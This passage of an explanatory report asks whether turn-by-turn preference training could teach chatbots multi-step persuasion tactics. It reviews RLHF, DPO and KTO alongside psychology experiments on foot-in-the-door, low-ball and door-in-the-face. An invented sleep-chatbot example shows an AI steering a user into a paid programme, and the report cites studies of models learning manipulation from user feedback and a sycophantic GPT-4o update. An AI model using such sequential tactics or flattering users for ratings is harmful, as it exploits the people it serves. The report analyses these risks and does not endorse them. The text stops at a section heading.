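# Can Turn-by-Turn Preference Training Teach Language Models Multi-Step Persuasion Tactics?

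## The question and how turn-by-turn preference training works

Preference training is the stage of building a chatbot in which people judge the model's replies and the developer adjusts the model to write more of what they liked. In the standard methods, a person judges one reply at a time, given the conversation so far. Some persuasion tactics, though, only work as a series of steps. Social psychologists have long studied several such tactics, including foot-in-the-door, in which someone gets agreement to a small request before making a larger one. The question is whether judgments of single replies could teach a language model to produce the whole series, even though nobody judged it as a whole.

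In an invented example, a man asks a health chatbot why he sleeps badly. The chatbot gives him two likely causes and asks whether he would leave his phone in another room, just for tonight. He says yes and gives the reply a thumbs up. They discuss caffeine for a while. Then the chatbot proposes a twelve-week paid sleep programme, adding that he has already taken the first step. He signs up and gives that reply a thumbs up too.

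The phone advice was sensible, and a reader who saw only that reply would have no complaint. Perhaps he would have bought the programme anyway, but suppose agreeing to something small did make him more likely to buy it. Training receives one rating for each reply and no human judgment about their order. It is not obvious whether those ratings are enough to make the model use that order more often.

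### From a rating to a changed model

A language model gives each possible reply a probability, given the conversation so far. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy. In *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of work on longer conversations, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) write the policy as π(r | h), the probability of reply r after history h. They also distinguish fixed transcripts, where the next user message is already written, from interactive settings, where the model's reply affects what the user says next. Multi-step persuasion needs an interactive setting because a small request achieves nothing until the user responds to it.

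Preference training changes the probabilities. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They began by training GPT-3 to imitate replies that people had written. Next they sampled between four and nine replies to the same prompt and had paid workers rank them; a ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs. On these pairs they trained a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number r. The numbers have to predict the workers' choices through this formula:

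P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If two replies have equal scores, each is equally likely to be preferred, and a lead of one point gives reply A about a 73% chance of being preferred. In the last stage, the policy generates new replies, the reward model scores them, and the PPO algorithm makes replies with high scores more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, because the reward model's scores become unreliable for text unlike anything the workers ranked. Each episode ends after one prompt, one reply and one reward.

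Developers can use the same kind of judgment in other ways. Reward-model reinforcement learning, the InstructGPT recipe, uses the data to train a scorer and then trains the language model to earn high scores from it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains directly on pairs of replies without a separate scorer. DPO raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one, with the largest adjustments on pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which trains on single replies labeled desirable or undesirable, so it can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as they are. Such labels are cheaper and more plentiful than pairs, and KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters.

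All of these methods can use turn-level ratings, in which a person judges one reply given the conversation before it. When a worker compares two candidates for the tenth reply, both follow the same nine exchanges. The comparison therefore does not evaluate those exchanges, even if they helped make the tenth reply welcome.

The alternative is a conversation-level rating, a single human judgment of a whole conversation. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) argue for it in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* because turn-level ratings, they say, miss good strategies. Their examples are moves whose worth shows only later. A seller who opens with too high a price looks foolish at that turn but may look shrewd by the end. A chatbot that asks for more details instead of answering is hard to rate before anyone has seen the user's reply and what the chatbot does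 with it. If they are right, turn-level ratings should also be less able to teach bad strategies of this kind, at least by the obvious route.

### Who gives the rating

An early step can only influence someone who went through it, so it matters a good deal whether the rater did.

Ouyang and colleagues paid about 40 contractors to rank replies to prompts that came mostly from OpenAI's customers. The contractors had to infer what each customer wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues note that their reading could differ from what the user meant. This distance may help protect annotators from persuasion. An annotator who reads the sleep conversation never agreed to move his own phone, so he might notice that the chatbot is exploiting the user's agreement to do so. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, suggest having one person talk to the system and another evaluate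 it, so that the evaluator avoids any manipulation.

In Anthropic's 2022 data collection, the same crowdworkers conversed with the model and judged its replies. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how workers held open-ended conversations in which they saw two candidate replies at every turn, picked the more helpful and honest one, and then wrote their next message. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. The chosen reply became part of the conversation, since the instructions had workers "choose one with which to proceed". Each choice therefore also determined the conversation history for the next comparison, and a worker who preferred a reply with a small request in it would continue the conversation with that request included.

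In a separate red-teaming task from the same project, workers tried to provoke harmful output and picked the *more* harmful reply. The conversation then continued from that reply, although the training treated it as the worse of the pair. The harmlessness conversations therefore got worse as they went on. Bai and colleagues concluded that, beyond the first turn, their models were never shown sophisticated answers to harmful requests, and they recommended that others continue the conversation from the better reply.

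These workers might have missed a sequential tactic. Anthropic told them that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and they agreed with the company's own researchers on only about 63% of comparisons. However, the model had few chances to make a small request and then a large one, because the task mostly had the workers making requests of it.

Ordinary users both talk to the model and rate its responses, without training or pay. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please, and wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". In an earlier statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy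 in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how users' interactions evolve over time.

Users also choose when to react, and they react more at some points in a conversation than at others. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on a million conversations with Meta AI, a tenth of which carried a "love" reaction. Those reactions tended to fall on encouraging messages, answers that seemed correct, and messages that closed a conversation pleasantly. The highest-scoring replies were often warm farewells. When users react this way, a tactic's result near the end of a conversation is more likely to be rated than a small request near the start. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a newer method that trains on users' follow-up messages instead of ratings.

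User feedback is worth keeping because the person in the conversation knows things that an outside judge misses. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise faulty replies with and without seeing the user's complaint, then selected the cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the fault. When the researchers had planted the faults and a larger model did the revising, an outside judge, itself a language model, preferred the fixed version only 54.6% of the time. On real conversations the figure was 34%, though there the check on what counted as fixed agreed only weakly with human annotators. Being in the conversation also exposes the user to whatever the chatbot has been doing in its earlier turns.

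### What counts as a sequential tactic

A sequential compliance tactic is an ordered set of moves in which an earlier move makes a person likelier to agree to a later request than the later request alone would. The earlier move is the set-up turn, and the move that benefits from it is the pay-off turn. With A for the set-up and B for the later request, the definition requires:

P(yes to B | A, then B) > P(yes to B | B alone)

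An experimenter can test this by randomly assigning people to conversations with or without the earlier move A, keeping the later request B word for word the same, and checking whether agreement to B falls without A. Removing A is enough to test foot-in-the-door. Removal fits less well with low-balling, where someone gets agreement to an attractive offer and then reveals the full cost, because the earlier move is part of the same offer. For low-balling, the experimenter should instead state the full cost before asking for agreement. Both groups then hear the same facts, so a drop in agreement must come from the order.

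The count has to include everyone who received A, even those who refused it. Suppose 30 people in 100 would buy the sleep programme if the chatbot simply offered it. With another 100, the chatbot asks about the phone first; 60 agree, and 30 of those 60 then buy, while the 40 who refused buy nothing. The purchase rate is 50% among those who agreed, but still 30% among everyone who was asked. The small request did not lead any more people to buy. The rate is higher among those who agreed only because it leaves out the 40 who refused.

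Some harmless conversations are hard to classify under the definition of a tactic. A travel assistant that asks which airport you prefer will get more agreement to its booking than one that guesses, because the question improves the offer. If the other assistant is given the airport in advance, so that both make the same offer, the advantage should disappear, unless answering questions itself makes people feel committed. Informed consent in stages, where a patient agrees to a blood test, then a scan, then an operation, may or may not involve a tactic. It does if agreement is higher in stages only because stopping halfway feels awkward, whatever the doctor intended, but not if patients who hear everything at the start agree to the operation just as often.

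Stepwise teaching meets the definition whenever the teacher asks for something. A pupil who has solved an easy problem is more likely to agree to try a hard one, even when the request is worded the same way. The definition therefore covers any influence with this structure, whether or not it is objectionable.

Kenton and colleagues call a system's communication manipulative when a person responds in a way that benefits the system, and does so because the communication bypassed their rational deliberation, gave them a faulty belief, desire or emotion, or made refusing worse for them. The benefit can be as simple as a higher reward in training. The pupil says yes because she can now do the problem, so her response does not meet this definition. Kenton and colleagues concede that the definition is broad and covers graphic warnings about smoking. It is useful here because it does not require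 intent, so it can be applied to a chatbot without settling whether a chatbot can want a sale.

This report is about models using multi-step tactics on people. Other research studies the reverse case, in which a user leads a model through a series of innocent requests toward one it would have refused if asked directly. That research is about the model's safeguards and does not show that models use the same tactic on people.

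### The argument in five premises

A chatbot could start using foot-in-the-door even if ratings didn't teach it to. It might copy sales talk from the text it first learned from. Or users might like both small, friendly suggestions and confident offers, each for its own sake, so that both become common and sometimes appear in the right order. Training *selects for* a tactic only when the tactic becomes more common because of the ratings it brings. In the sleep example, the phone request would have to become more common because of the approval that comes with the later sale.

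No known training experiment directly tests whether a model learns foot-in-the-door this way. The argument that it does has five premises, and selection through compliance requires all five to be true.

1. *Such sequences work on people.* This is a matter for psychological experiments, and the answer need not be the same for every tactic.

2. *They work when a chatbot uses them.* A person who has said yes to a neighbour may want to seem consistent. It is less clear that anyone minds seeming inconsistent to software.

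3. *The compliance raises ratings.* The man who buys the sleep programme may be pleased with it, or may feel cornered and press thumbs down. Timing favours the chatbot, since, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out, users can approve of a reply whose bad effects appear only later. With an annotator who reads someone else's conversation the premise changes: that annotator complied with nothing, and would have to reward the sight of another person's compliance.

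4. *Training reinforces the early step.* The approval arrives at the pay-off turn, and something has to carry it back to the set-up turn. Whether anything does depends largely on whether training credits each reply with its own rating alone (myopic optimization) or with the ratings of later turns as well (full-return optimization).

5. *The model produces the sequence often enough for training to find it.* Training can only strengthen what turns up in its data. If a model makes a suitable small request in one conversation out of 50, and follows it with the matching large request in one out of 20 of those, the pair appears once in 1,000 conversations, and users will have rated both turns in only some of them.

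Williams and colleagues provide some evidence on that last premise. They started from a small Llama model with ordinary safety training and ran repeated rounds of KTO on thumbs up and down from simulated users, some of whom approved of harmful replies. The model learned to give such replies within a few rounds, though it could find them only through random sampling. But those conversations were one or two turns long. A small request that helps only after a discussion of caffeine is harder to find by chance.

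## Foot-in-the-door, low-ball, door-in-the-face and staged disclosure

The premise about people has by far the most evidence of the five. Social psychologists have run experiments on sequential tactics since the 1960s. Nearly all of these experiments compare people who hear only the final request with people who hear something else first.

In foot-in-the-door, the requester gets the person to agree to a small request before making a larger one. In low-balling, the person agrees to what the requester actually wants, and the requester then makes the terms worse. In door-in-the-face, the requester asks for far too much, is refused, and then asks for something smaller. In staged disclosure, the requester controls the order in which information comes out, either by holding back facts until the person has committed or by drawing gradually larger disclosures from the person.

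The sleep chatbot used foot-in-the-door, but it could use the other tactics too. It could low-ball the man by getting him to agree to a $40 programme and only then mentioning a $15 registration fee. It could use door-in-the-face by proposing a year of private coaching, expecting him to refuse, and then offering the twelve-week programme. For staged disclosure, it might first ask about his bedtime and work up to questions about his marriage.

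### Foot-in-the-door

Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance without pressure*, ran the experiments that gave foot-in-the-door its name. Dolinski (2016), in *Techniques of Social Influence*, thinks they were probably the first experiments on any influence technique. Freedman and Fraser telephoned housewives and asked whether several men from a consumer organisation could come into their homes and classify all their household products. About 22% of the women who heard only this request agreed. Another group had received a call a few days earlier asking about the soaps they used, and the vast majority had answered. In that group, 53% agreed to the visit.

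Feeling that they knew the caller doesn't seem to explain why those women agreed. Freedman and Fraser tested this with two more groups. In one, the first caller only described the organisation and asked for nothing, and 28% later agreed to the visit. In the other, the women agreed to answer the soap questions, but the caller said he was just signing people up and didn't ask the questions. Of these, 33% agreed to the visit. Neither figure is significantly higher than 22%.

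The 33% group matters for chatbots because a person who tells a chatbot that he will leave his phone in another room tonight has agreed to something but hasn't yet done it. He is more like the women who only signed up than the women who answered the questions.

In the second experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked homeowners for permission to put a large billboard about careful driving in their front yards. Two weeks earlier, a different person with no apparent connection to the billboard had asked most of them for a small favour, either to display a small sign or to sign a petition. The sign or petition was about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful.

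| Small favour two weeks earlier | Agreed to the billboard | People in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Display a sign about safe driving | 76% | 25 |
| Sign a petition about safe driving | 48% | 23 |
| Display a sign about keeping California beautiful | 48% | 21 |
| Sign a petition about keeping California beautiful | 47% | 19 |
| None | 17% | 24 |

The bottom two rows are the most surprising. Signing a petition about scenery seems to have made people much more willing to accept a billboard about driving, from a stranger, two weeks later. But the groups were small. In a group of 21, 48% is ten people, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 68%. All four groups agreed more often than the control group, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

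The evidence for an advantage in matching the two requests is even weaker, since it comes from one group of 25. A later experiment, *Compliance in the foot-in-the-door technique as a function of issue similarity* (1976), found that matching the issue of the two requests made no difference to compliance. When the issues did match, though, a persuasive message and a small request had a cumulative effect.

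A later experiment by Dolinski suggests that trying to help with the first request is enough, even if the attempt fails. A man asked passers-by the way to a street that didn't exist, and they thought about it before telling him they didn't know. About 100 metres further on, a woman asked them to watch her heavy bag for a few minutes. Of those who had met the man, 58% agreed, compared with 34% of those who had not. Summarising several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, Dolinski reports that the tactic works whether or not the same person makes both requests. Dolinski also reports that the delay between requests matters little on average, although an immediate second request from the same person is a harder case.

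People who refuse the small request nearly always refuse the large one too, so the tactic gains little if many refuse at the first step. In the soap survey, so few women refused that this hardly mattered. More people might refuse a chatbot's small requests.

### Low-ball

Robert Cialdini and colleagues got the idea for their 1978 low-ball experiments from car dealers. A salesman quotes an unusually good price, the customer takes a test drive and decides to buy, and then the salesman says his manager won't approve the price. Many customers still buy the car at the higher price.

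In the first experiment, the researchers invited students to take part in a psychology study that began at seven in the morning. They told the control group about the early start at once, and 31% agreed to come. They asked the other group whether they would take part, waited for a yes, and only then mentioned the time and asked again. Of these students, 56% agreed. The low-balled students were also more likely to turn up at seven, with 18 of 34 doing so, against 7 of 29 in the control group. Both groups knew about the early start before they gave their final answer, but only the low-balled students had already said yes.

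*The low-ball compliance procedure* (Burger and Caputo, 2015) pooled 19 published studies with 1,749 participants. Of the people who were low-balled, 53.7% complied with the more demanding request, compared with 32.6% of those who heard the full terms from the start. This gap is large but probably somewhat overstated, because the search covered only academic journals, which are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. Burger and Caputo also added up the raw counts, so a study with groups of unequal size can skew the totals. One study from 1987 contributed 64 low-balled people, of whom 75% complied, and only 24 controls, of whom 4% did.

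The low-ball tactic seems to fail when the cost goes up a lot. In an experiment that Burger and Caputo describe, researchers asked everyone for a total of $2 for the American Cancer Society. In the control group, which heard the full amount at once, 26% gave it. Others agreed to a smaller sum before hearing the request for the rest. Compliance was 41% when the first request was $1.50, 19% when it was $1, and 11% when it was 50 cents. Across five studies in which the final cost was at least 50% higher than the first, low-balled people complied less often than controls (28% against 36%), though a difference of that size could be due to chance.

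Burger and Caputo suggest that a big jump may work less well because it strikes people as a trick and makes them resist, or because it looks expensive next to the first price. Nobody has tested either explanation directly. If the pattern is real, users might accept the sleep chatbot's $15 fee on a $40 programme but not a $60 fee. Training on results would then push a model towards smaller increases, which are also harder to spot.

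### Door-in-the-face

*Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance* (Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues, 1975) reports the first door-in-the-face experiment, in which assistants asked university students to help with young offenders. When the assistants made only the target request, a two-hour trip to the zoo, 17% of students agreed. They first asked another group to act as counsellors for two hours a week over two years, which everybody refused. When they then asked this group for the zoo trip instead, 50% agreed.

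Refusing the two-year commitment increased agreement much more than hearing about it did. A third group heard about both options and could pick either, and 25% chose the zoo, so the contrast between two years and two hours may have helped a little. In a separate experiment, the assistants first asked for a two-hour trip to a museum and then, whatever the answer, for a two-hour trip to the zoo. A third of the students agreed to the zoo, the same rate as among students who heard only that request. The retreat to a smaller request therefore seems to be essential, because asking twice was not enough.

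In *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, Genschow, Westfal and colleagues replicated this experiment. They returned to the 1975 procedure because most failed replications in social psychology had concerned findings from the 1990s or later. In his article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time?*, Genschow says the team approached 410 people on the University of Cologne campus, compared with 72 students in Arizona in the original. They asked the same questions and found "almost the exact same data pattern".

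No known preregistered study (one in which researchers commit to their analysis before collecting data) has repeated the 1966 foot-in-the-door experiments. Door-in-the-face is therefore better supported as a specific procedure, although researchers have tested foot-in-the-door in more settings.

People don't always do what they agree to do. According to the University at Buffalo, a meta-analysis by Thomas Feeley and colleagues found that door-in-the-face gets people to agree to the smaller request but is far less successful at getting them to hand over the money. In the low-ball experiment, by contrast, nearly all the students who did not withdraw their agreement turned up. This difference matters for a chatbot trained on ratings, because a conversation records what the user agrees to but usually not what the user does afterwards.

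Door-in-the-face can also reduce compliance. In a study that Dolinski describes, Magdalena Paska asked drivers to sign a petition for abolishing disabled parking spaces at a supermarket, and 37.5% signed. When she first asked drivers to help collect signatures, which they all refused, only 12.5% then signed. In a second experiment, with a petition against public support for homeless people, a third of students signed when they heard only that request, and none did after refusing a larger one. Perhaps refusing the larger request gave people time to notice what they objected to.

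Some people may react this way even to good causes. University of Texas at Austin's *Popular Door-in-the-Face Persuasion Strategy Can Sometimes Backfire, Study Shows* (2013) reports three experiments with 710 people, in which the tactic could backfire with those who tend to think abstractly. The suggested reason is that they take their own refusal as a sign that they are selfish, and then act selfishly.

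### Staged disclosure

Staged disclosure means holding back facts until the person has committed. When the missing fact makes the request more demanding, this is low-balling, and the evidence above applies. But a requester could also hold back a side effect, a cheaper alternative or who earns a commission, and the low-ball experiments provide little evidence about those. A person who learns late about a commission may start to doubt everything they were told before, whereas learning late about an early start time gives them no reason to distrust anyone.

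Getting a person to disclose information in stages resembles foot-in-the-door, except that the requests are for answers rather than favours. Jacob Hornik and Tamar Zaig tested this approach in 1991 in telephone surveys on subjects that many people refuse to discuss with strangers, including their income, their children's sex education and whether they watched pornographic films. When the interviewers started with less invasive personal questions, readiness to answer the sensitive ones rose by a double-digit margin, according to Dolinski.

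The best-known theory of how disclosure deepens is social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor published in 1973. They proposed that people getting to know each other start with superficial topics and gradually move to private ones. People continue as long as the exchange feels more rewarding than risky, and one person's openness encourages the other's. The theory describes how ordinary friendships form, so a conversation growing more personal isn't evidence of a tactic. Under the definition used here, it becomes a sequential compliance tactic if one person asks for private information and their earlier questions make the other more likely to give it.

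Hornik and Zaig's result only partly fits the theory. Their interviewers revealed nothing about themselves, so an exchange of confidences can't explain why people opened up. The study also measured only whether people answered, so it remains open whether someone who has told an interviewer about his income and marriage is then more likely to buy something from him.

Door-to-door salesmen use a version called the four walls technique, which does end in a sale. The salesman asks questions with predictable answers, such as whether health is important and whether the body needs vitamins. After the customer has said yes a few times, he offers to sell them vitamins. A French team led by Nicolas Guéguen tried to test this in 2013. They asked men in the street to take home a 45-question survey about food, and 30% agreed. Among men who had first answered eight short questions about odd jobs around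 the house, 60% agreed if their answers were mostly no, and 83% if they were mostly yes.

However, assembling a storage unit has nothing to do with food, so nothing the men had said committed them to filling in the survey. As Dolinski points out, the experiment shows foot-in-the-door plus some unexplained benefit from saying yes, but does not test the salesman's own method. The French team also reported only how many men agreed to fill in the survey, not how many sent it back.

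### How large the effects are

These tactics usually have smaller effects than the famous experiments suggest. In a 1984 meta-analysis, James Dillard, John Hunter and Michael Burgoon found average effects of r = .17 for foot-in-the-door and r = .15 for door-in-the-face, and only when the request served a prosocial cause such as a charity.

Here r is the correlation between hearing the first request and agreeing to the second. For two groups of equal size it is:

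r = (p₁ − p₂) / (2√(p(1 − p)))

where p₁ and p₂ are the proportions who agree with and without the tactic, and p is the average of the two. When about half of all people agree, the bottom of the fraction is close to 1, so r can be read directly as a difference in proportions. An r of .17 then means roughly 17 percentage points, for instance a rise from 41.5% to 58.5%. When agreement is rarer the same r means less. If the average is 10%, it corresponds to about ten points, a rise from roughly 5% to 15%.

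A tactic with r = .17 could gain a charity 17 more donors for every 100 people it asks. Squaring r correctly shows that the tactic explains only 3% of the variation in compliance, but that figure makes a useful effect sound negligible.

By the same formula, r is about .32 for the soap survey, .59 for the best billboard group and .35 for the 1975 zoo experiment. All are about twice the later averages or more, as one would expect if small experiments with striking results become famous. For low-balling, Burger and Caputo calculated an r of .21 across their 19 studies. This doesn't prove that low-balling is the stronger tactic, since the people, requests and pooling methods all differed.

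The restriction to prosocial causes is a problem for the sleep chatbot, which is selling something, but the restriction is probably not absolute. Konrad Maj found in 2002 that students were more likely to buy course materials after a low-ball, and Dolinski cites an experiment in which door-in-the-face increased sales of home-made cheese. But most of the evidence concerns strangers asking for help with surveys, petitions and good causes, so it would be risky to assume that a commercial request gains 17 points.

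### Why the tactics might work

The explanations matter because each suggests different conditions under which a tactic should fail. The traditional explanation for foot-in-the-door is self-perception, the psychologist Daryl Bem's idea that people often work out what they are like by observing what they do. Someone who does a small favour without pay or pressure sees no outside reason for doing it, so he concludes that he is a helpful person and therefore agrees to the large request that follows.

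If that is right, paying people for the first favour should spoil the effect, because they can attribute their help to the money. Miron Zuckerman and colleagues tested this in 1979. They telephoned people for a five-minute conversation about pedestrian safety and offered half of them $1.50. Two days later, a different researcher asked for a 25-minute interview about household products. Of those who had helped for nothing, 64% agreed, compared with 33% of those offered money and 45% of people who heard only the second request.

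An experiment by Seymour Uranowitz had a similar result. He asked women in supermarkets to guard his shopping while he looked for something he had lost. He told some that it was his wallet, which gave them an obvious reason to help, and others that it was a dollar bill, which gave them a weaker one. Soon afterwards another researcher dropped a parcel. Of the women who had helped over the dollar, 80% told her she had dropped it, compared with 45% of those who had helped over the wallet and 35% of women who had not been involved.

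Neither experiment measured whether participants' self-image had changed. Donald Gorassini and James Olson measured this in 1995. Their participants helped to prepare an experiment for a few minutes, filled in a questionnaire about how altruistic they were, and then heard a request to take part in a time-consuming study. Compared with a control group, they rated themselves as more altruistic and were more likely to agree, as self-perception theory predicts. But those who had come to see themselves as more altruistic were no more likely to agree than the control group. The extra agreement came from people whose view of themselves had not changed.

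This counts against the traditional explanation, though perhaps not decisively, since the questionnaire could have missed a change in some other belief, such as "I support good causes". Dolinski also objects that people must have agreed to some requests and turned down others in the two weeks between the small sign and the billboard. If each one changed their self-image, the later ones should have outweighed the effect of the first favour. He suggests that people do small favours automatically and draw a conclusion about themselves only when the large request makes them stop, think and remember having done something similar.

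Another explanation is that people want to be consistent with what they have already done, whether or not it changes their view of themselves. Cialdini, Trost and Newsom (1995) used a questionnaire to measure how much people valued consistency. They then asked everyone to answer 50 survey questions, but had some people answer three short questions first. Among people who valued consistency highly, the short questions raised agreement from 50% to 66%. Among the rest, agreement was about 70% either way. This fits the explanation, but with only about 50 people in each of the two high-consistency groups, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten.

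Low-balling also depends on a commitment, but researchers disagree about what the commitment is to. Cialdini and colleagues thought it was to the action, so a student who has decided to take part in a study wants to go through with it. Jerry Burger and Richard Petty suspected that people feel they owe something to the person who asked. They got students to agree to an experiment for course credit, then withdrew the credit and repeated the request. A commitment to the action should hold even if a different researcher makes the second request. When the same researcher asked again, 11 of 20 students agreed. When a different researcher asked, 3 of 20 agreed, compared with 4 of 20 in the control group.

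Maj's sale of course materials also suggests that the relationship matters. When the seller apologised for having quoted $15 instead of $20, 62.5% of the students bought them. When he corrected the price without apologising, fewer than 25% did, compared with about 34% in the control group. Burger and Caputo suggest a third possible explanation, that people don't want to look unreliable. In two studies, the low-ball worked less well when researchers interrupted people before they could say yes aloud to the first offer. All three explanations could be true at once.

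Cialdini and colleagues proposed that door-in-the-face works through reciprocity. The requester makes a concession by asking for less, and the other person feels obliged to make one too. This explains why the tactic stops working when someone else makes the second request, and SPSP reports that further analyses in the Cologne replication supported the reciprocity explanation. But a bigger concession should then create a bigger obligation, and meta-analyses find that the size of the concession makes no difference. It is also harder to explain why the effect disappears within days, since people return favours even years later. In an experiment by Arnie Cann and colleagues, 62% of people agreed to hand out road safety brochures when that was the only request. Nearly 90% agreed when asked straight after refusing a larger request, but only 50% agreed when asked a week or more later.

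Daniel O'Keefe and Marianne Figge think guilt explains the door-in-the-face effect. Guilt fades with time and doesn't depend on how much smaller the second request is. It would also account for the weaker results with commercial requests, since few people feel guilty about refusing to buy something. One problem is that helping anyone should relieve guilt, so it should not matter who makes the second request.

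### What a failed replication means for foot-in-the-door

Free choice matters in the self-perception account because an outside reason for doing the first favour is supposed to cancel the favour's effect. Choice has a similar role in research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own views. In the usual experiment, known as induced compliance, students write an essay in favour of something they oppose. Students who are reminded that they can refuse are supposed to change their opinion more than those who are simply told to write the essay.

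Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested the claim with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Most of the essays argued for higher tuition fees, and students then rated their support on a scale from 1 to 9. Those given a free choice about whether to write averaged 2.60 and those given no choice averaged 2.66, a difference of −0.03 standard deviations. A third group, who wrote about a neutral topic, averaged 2.14. Writing the arguments therefore seemed to shift opinions a little, by 0.26 standard deviations, but feeling free to refuse made practically no difference.

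Critics objected that students in the low-choice group did not feel very constrained. They rated their freedom to decline at 4.4 out of 9, against 6.5 in the free-choice group. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, accept that this gives some grounds for scepticism, but point out that nine earlier studies reported even higher ratings in their low-choice groups and still counted as support for the theory. Another critique, *Was this Registered Report pilot tested?*, criticises the article for not mentioning a pilot test, although the laboratories did pretest the essay topics.

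These results don't refute foot-in-the-door, because the laboratories made no second, larger request and measured opinions, not what people would agree to do. The students also argued against their own views, whereas the small favour in foot-in-the-door is usually something people don't mind doing. The small shift in opinion among those who wrote the essays fits the general idea that acting a certain way can change what a person thinks, although the students may have found their own arguments convincing.

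The failure does weaken one line of support for the self-perception explanation. Zuckerman's payment study and Uranowitz's supermarket study both rely on the idea that an outside reason for an action cancels the action's effect, and the largest test of a closely related idea found no support for it. The failure also gives reason to doubt the quality of experiments from that period. Sleegers and colleagues list about a hundred earlier induced-compliance experiments, most with fewer than 25 people per condition and none preregistered. The groups in the billboard experiment were similarly small.

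The foot-in-the-door effect may not have a single mechanism. Burger (1999) reviewed the research in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* and argued that a small request sets off several processes together. Self-perception, consistency and commitment can raise compliance, while reactance, the urge to resist pressure, can lower it. Their combined effect could explain why some experiments find a large increase, some no effect and some a decrease. If so, the average effect of r = .17 is a poor predictor of the effect of any particular pair of requests.

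The explanations also differ in how much they need a human requester. Seeing oneself as helpful, or wanting to be consistent, concerns a person's own past behaviour, and in the billboard experiment a stranger benefited from it. Low-balling and door-in-the-face seem to depend more on who is asking. If people accept a worse offer because they feel they owe it to the person who made it, the tactic should be much less effective when they feel no such obligation.

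## Whether the tactics work for chatbots and raise their ratings

In the classic foot-in-the-door experiments, days or weeks usually passed between the two requests, and often a different person made the second one. A chatbot makes both requests itself within minutes, and the tactic may work worst under those conditions.

### Asking again within minutes

Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, varied the delay and the requester separately. Their participants agreed to a small request and then heard a larger one, either immediately or two days later, and from either the same person or someone else. A control group heard only the larger request. Three of the four combinations raised agreement, but when the same person asked again immediately, participants were less likely to agree than the control group. The comparison was, if anything, biased in the tactic's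 favour, because everyone who heard two requests had already agreed to one, whereas the control group presumably included some people who would have refused both.

Other experiments that took place in a single encounter found the opposite. In 1978 Peter Reingen asked students to donate to a heart disease charity, and he was much more successful when he first had them answer a few questions about the charity. The French street survey about food also took place in one encounter.

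Chartrand and colleagues found a problem only when the same person made both requests with no delay between them, which is the one combination that matters for chatbots. Immediate requests from a second person worked. The meta-analyses in which the delay mattered little on average could hide this failure, because their averages include both kinds of immediate request.

The successful experiments may have worked because the second request continued the first. People answered a few questions and then agreed to answer more, or answered questions about a charity and then gave it money. Psychologists call the first of these the continued-questions procedure. When the second request is a separate favour, someone who has just helped may reasonably think he has done his share. If this is right, the sleep chatbot has a better chance when it moves from the phone to a sleep programme than to a credit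 card. The discussion of caffeine in between might also help, but these experiments don't cover it, because they tested only second requests made immediately or two days later.

### A bank chatbot that asked for feedback

The most direct test of foot-in-the-door by a chatbot used the continued-questions procedure. The researchers built a mock customer-service chatbot for an online bank with IBM's Watson Assistant. German participants asked it whether their debit card would work in the United States. After answering, the chatbot asked whether they would fill in a five-to-seven-minute questionnaire. In half of the conditions, it asked for a quick rating of one to five stars before making this request. Participants who had given the rating had about 2.5 times the odds of agreeing to the questionnaire.

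The researchers also varied how human the chatbot seemed. In one version it introduced itself as Alex, made small talk and responded to how the user was feeling. This version had about four times the odds of getting a yes, so a friendly manner seems to have mattered more than the small request. The small request had no stronger effect on people who felt more as if someone was there. The researchers took this as a sign that the tactic works because people want to be consistent with themselves, which would not require a human requester. However, the study had only 153 participants, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

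The main result has a more serious problem. The researchers removed 22 participants who refused to give a star rating, but they could not remove the people in the control group who would have refused, because nobody there had the chance to. As with the invented purchase rates for the sleep programme, leaving refusers out of only one group can create an apparent effect where there is none.

The size of this problem depends on how many people agree to the questionnaire without a small request first. The table gives three possible rates, assuming that the chatbot asked about 90 people for stars and that the 22 who refused would also have refused the questionnaire.

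| Agree with no small request | Agree, among those who gave stars | Agree, among everyone asked for stars |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 52% | 39% |
| 50% | 71% | 54% |
| 70% | 85% | 64% |

The middle column follows from the reported odds. The right-hand column is the one that matters for the definition of a tactic, and there the gain shrinks to nine points or four, or becomes a loss of six. With about 90 people in each group, even a nine-point gain could easily be due to chance. The experiment is therefore compatible with foot-in-the-door working for chatbots, but is only weak evidence for it.

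### Web pages and robots

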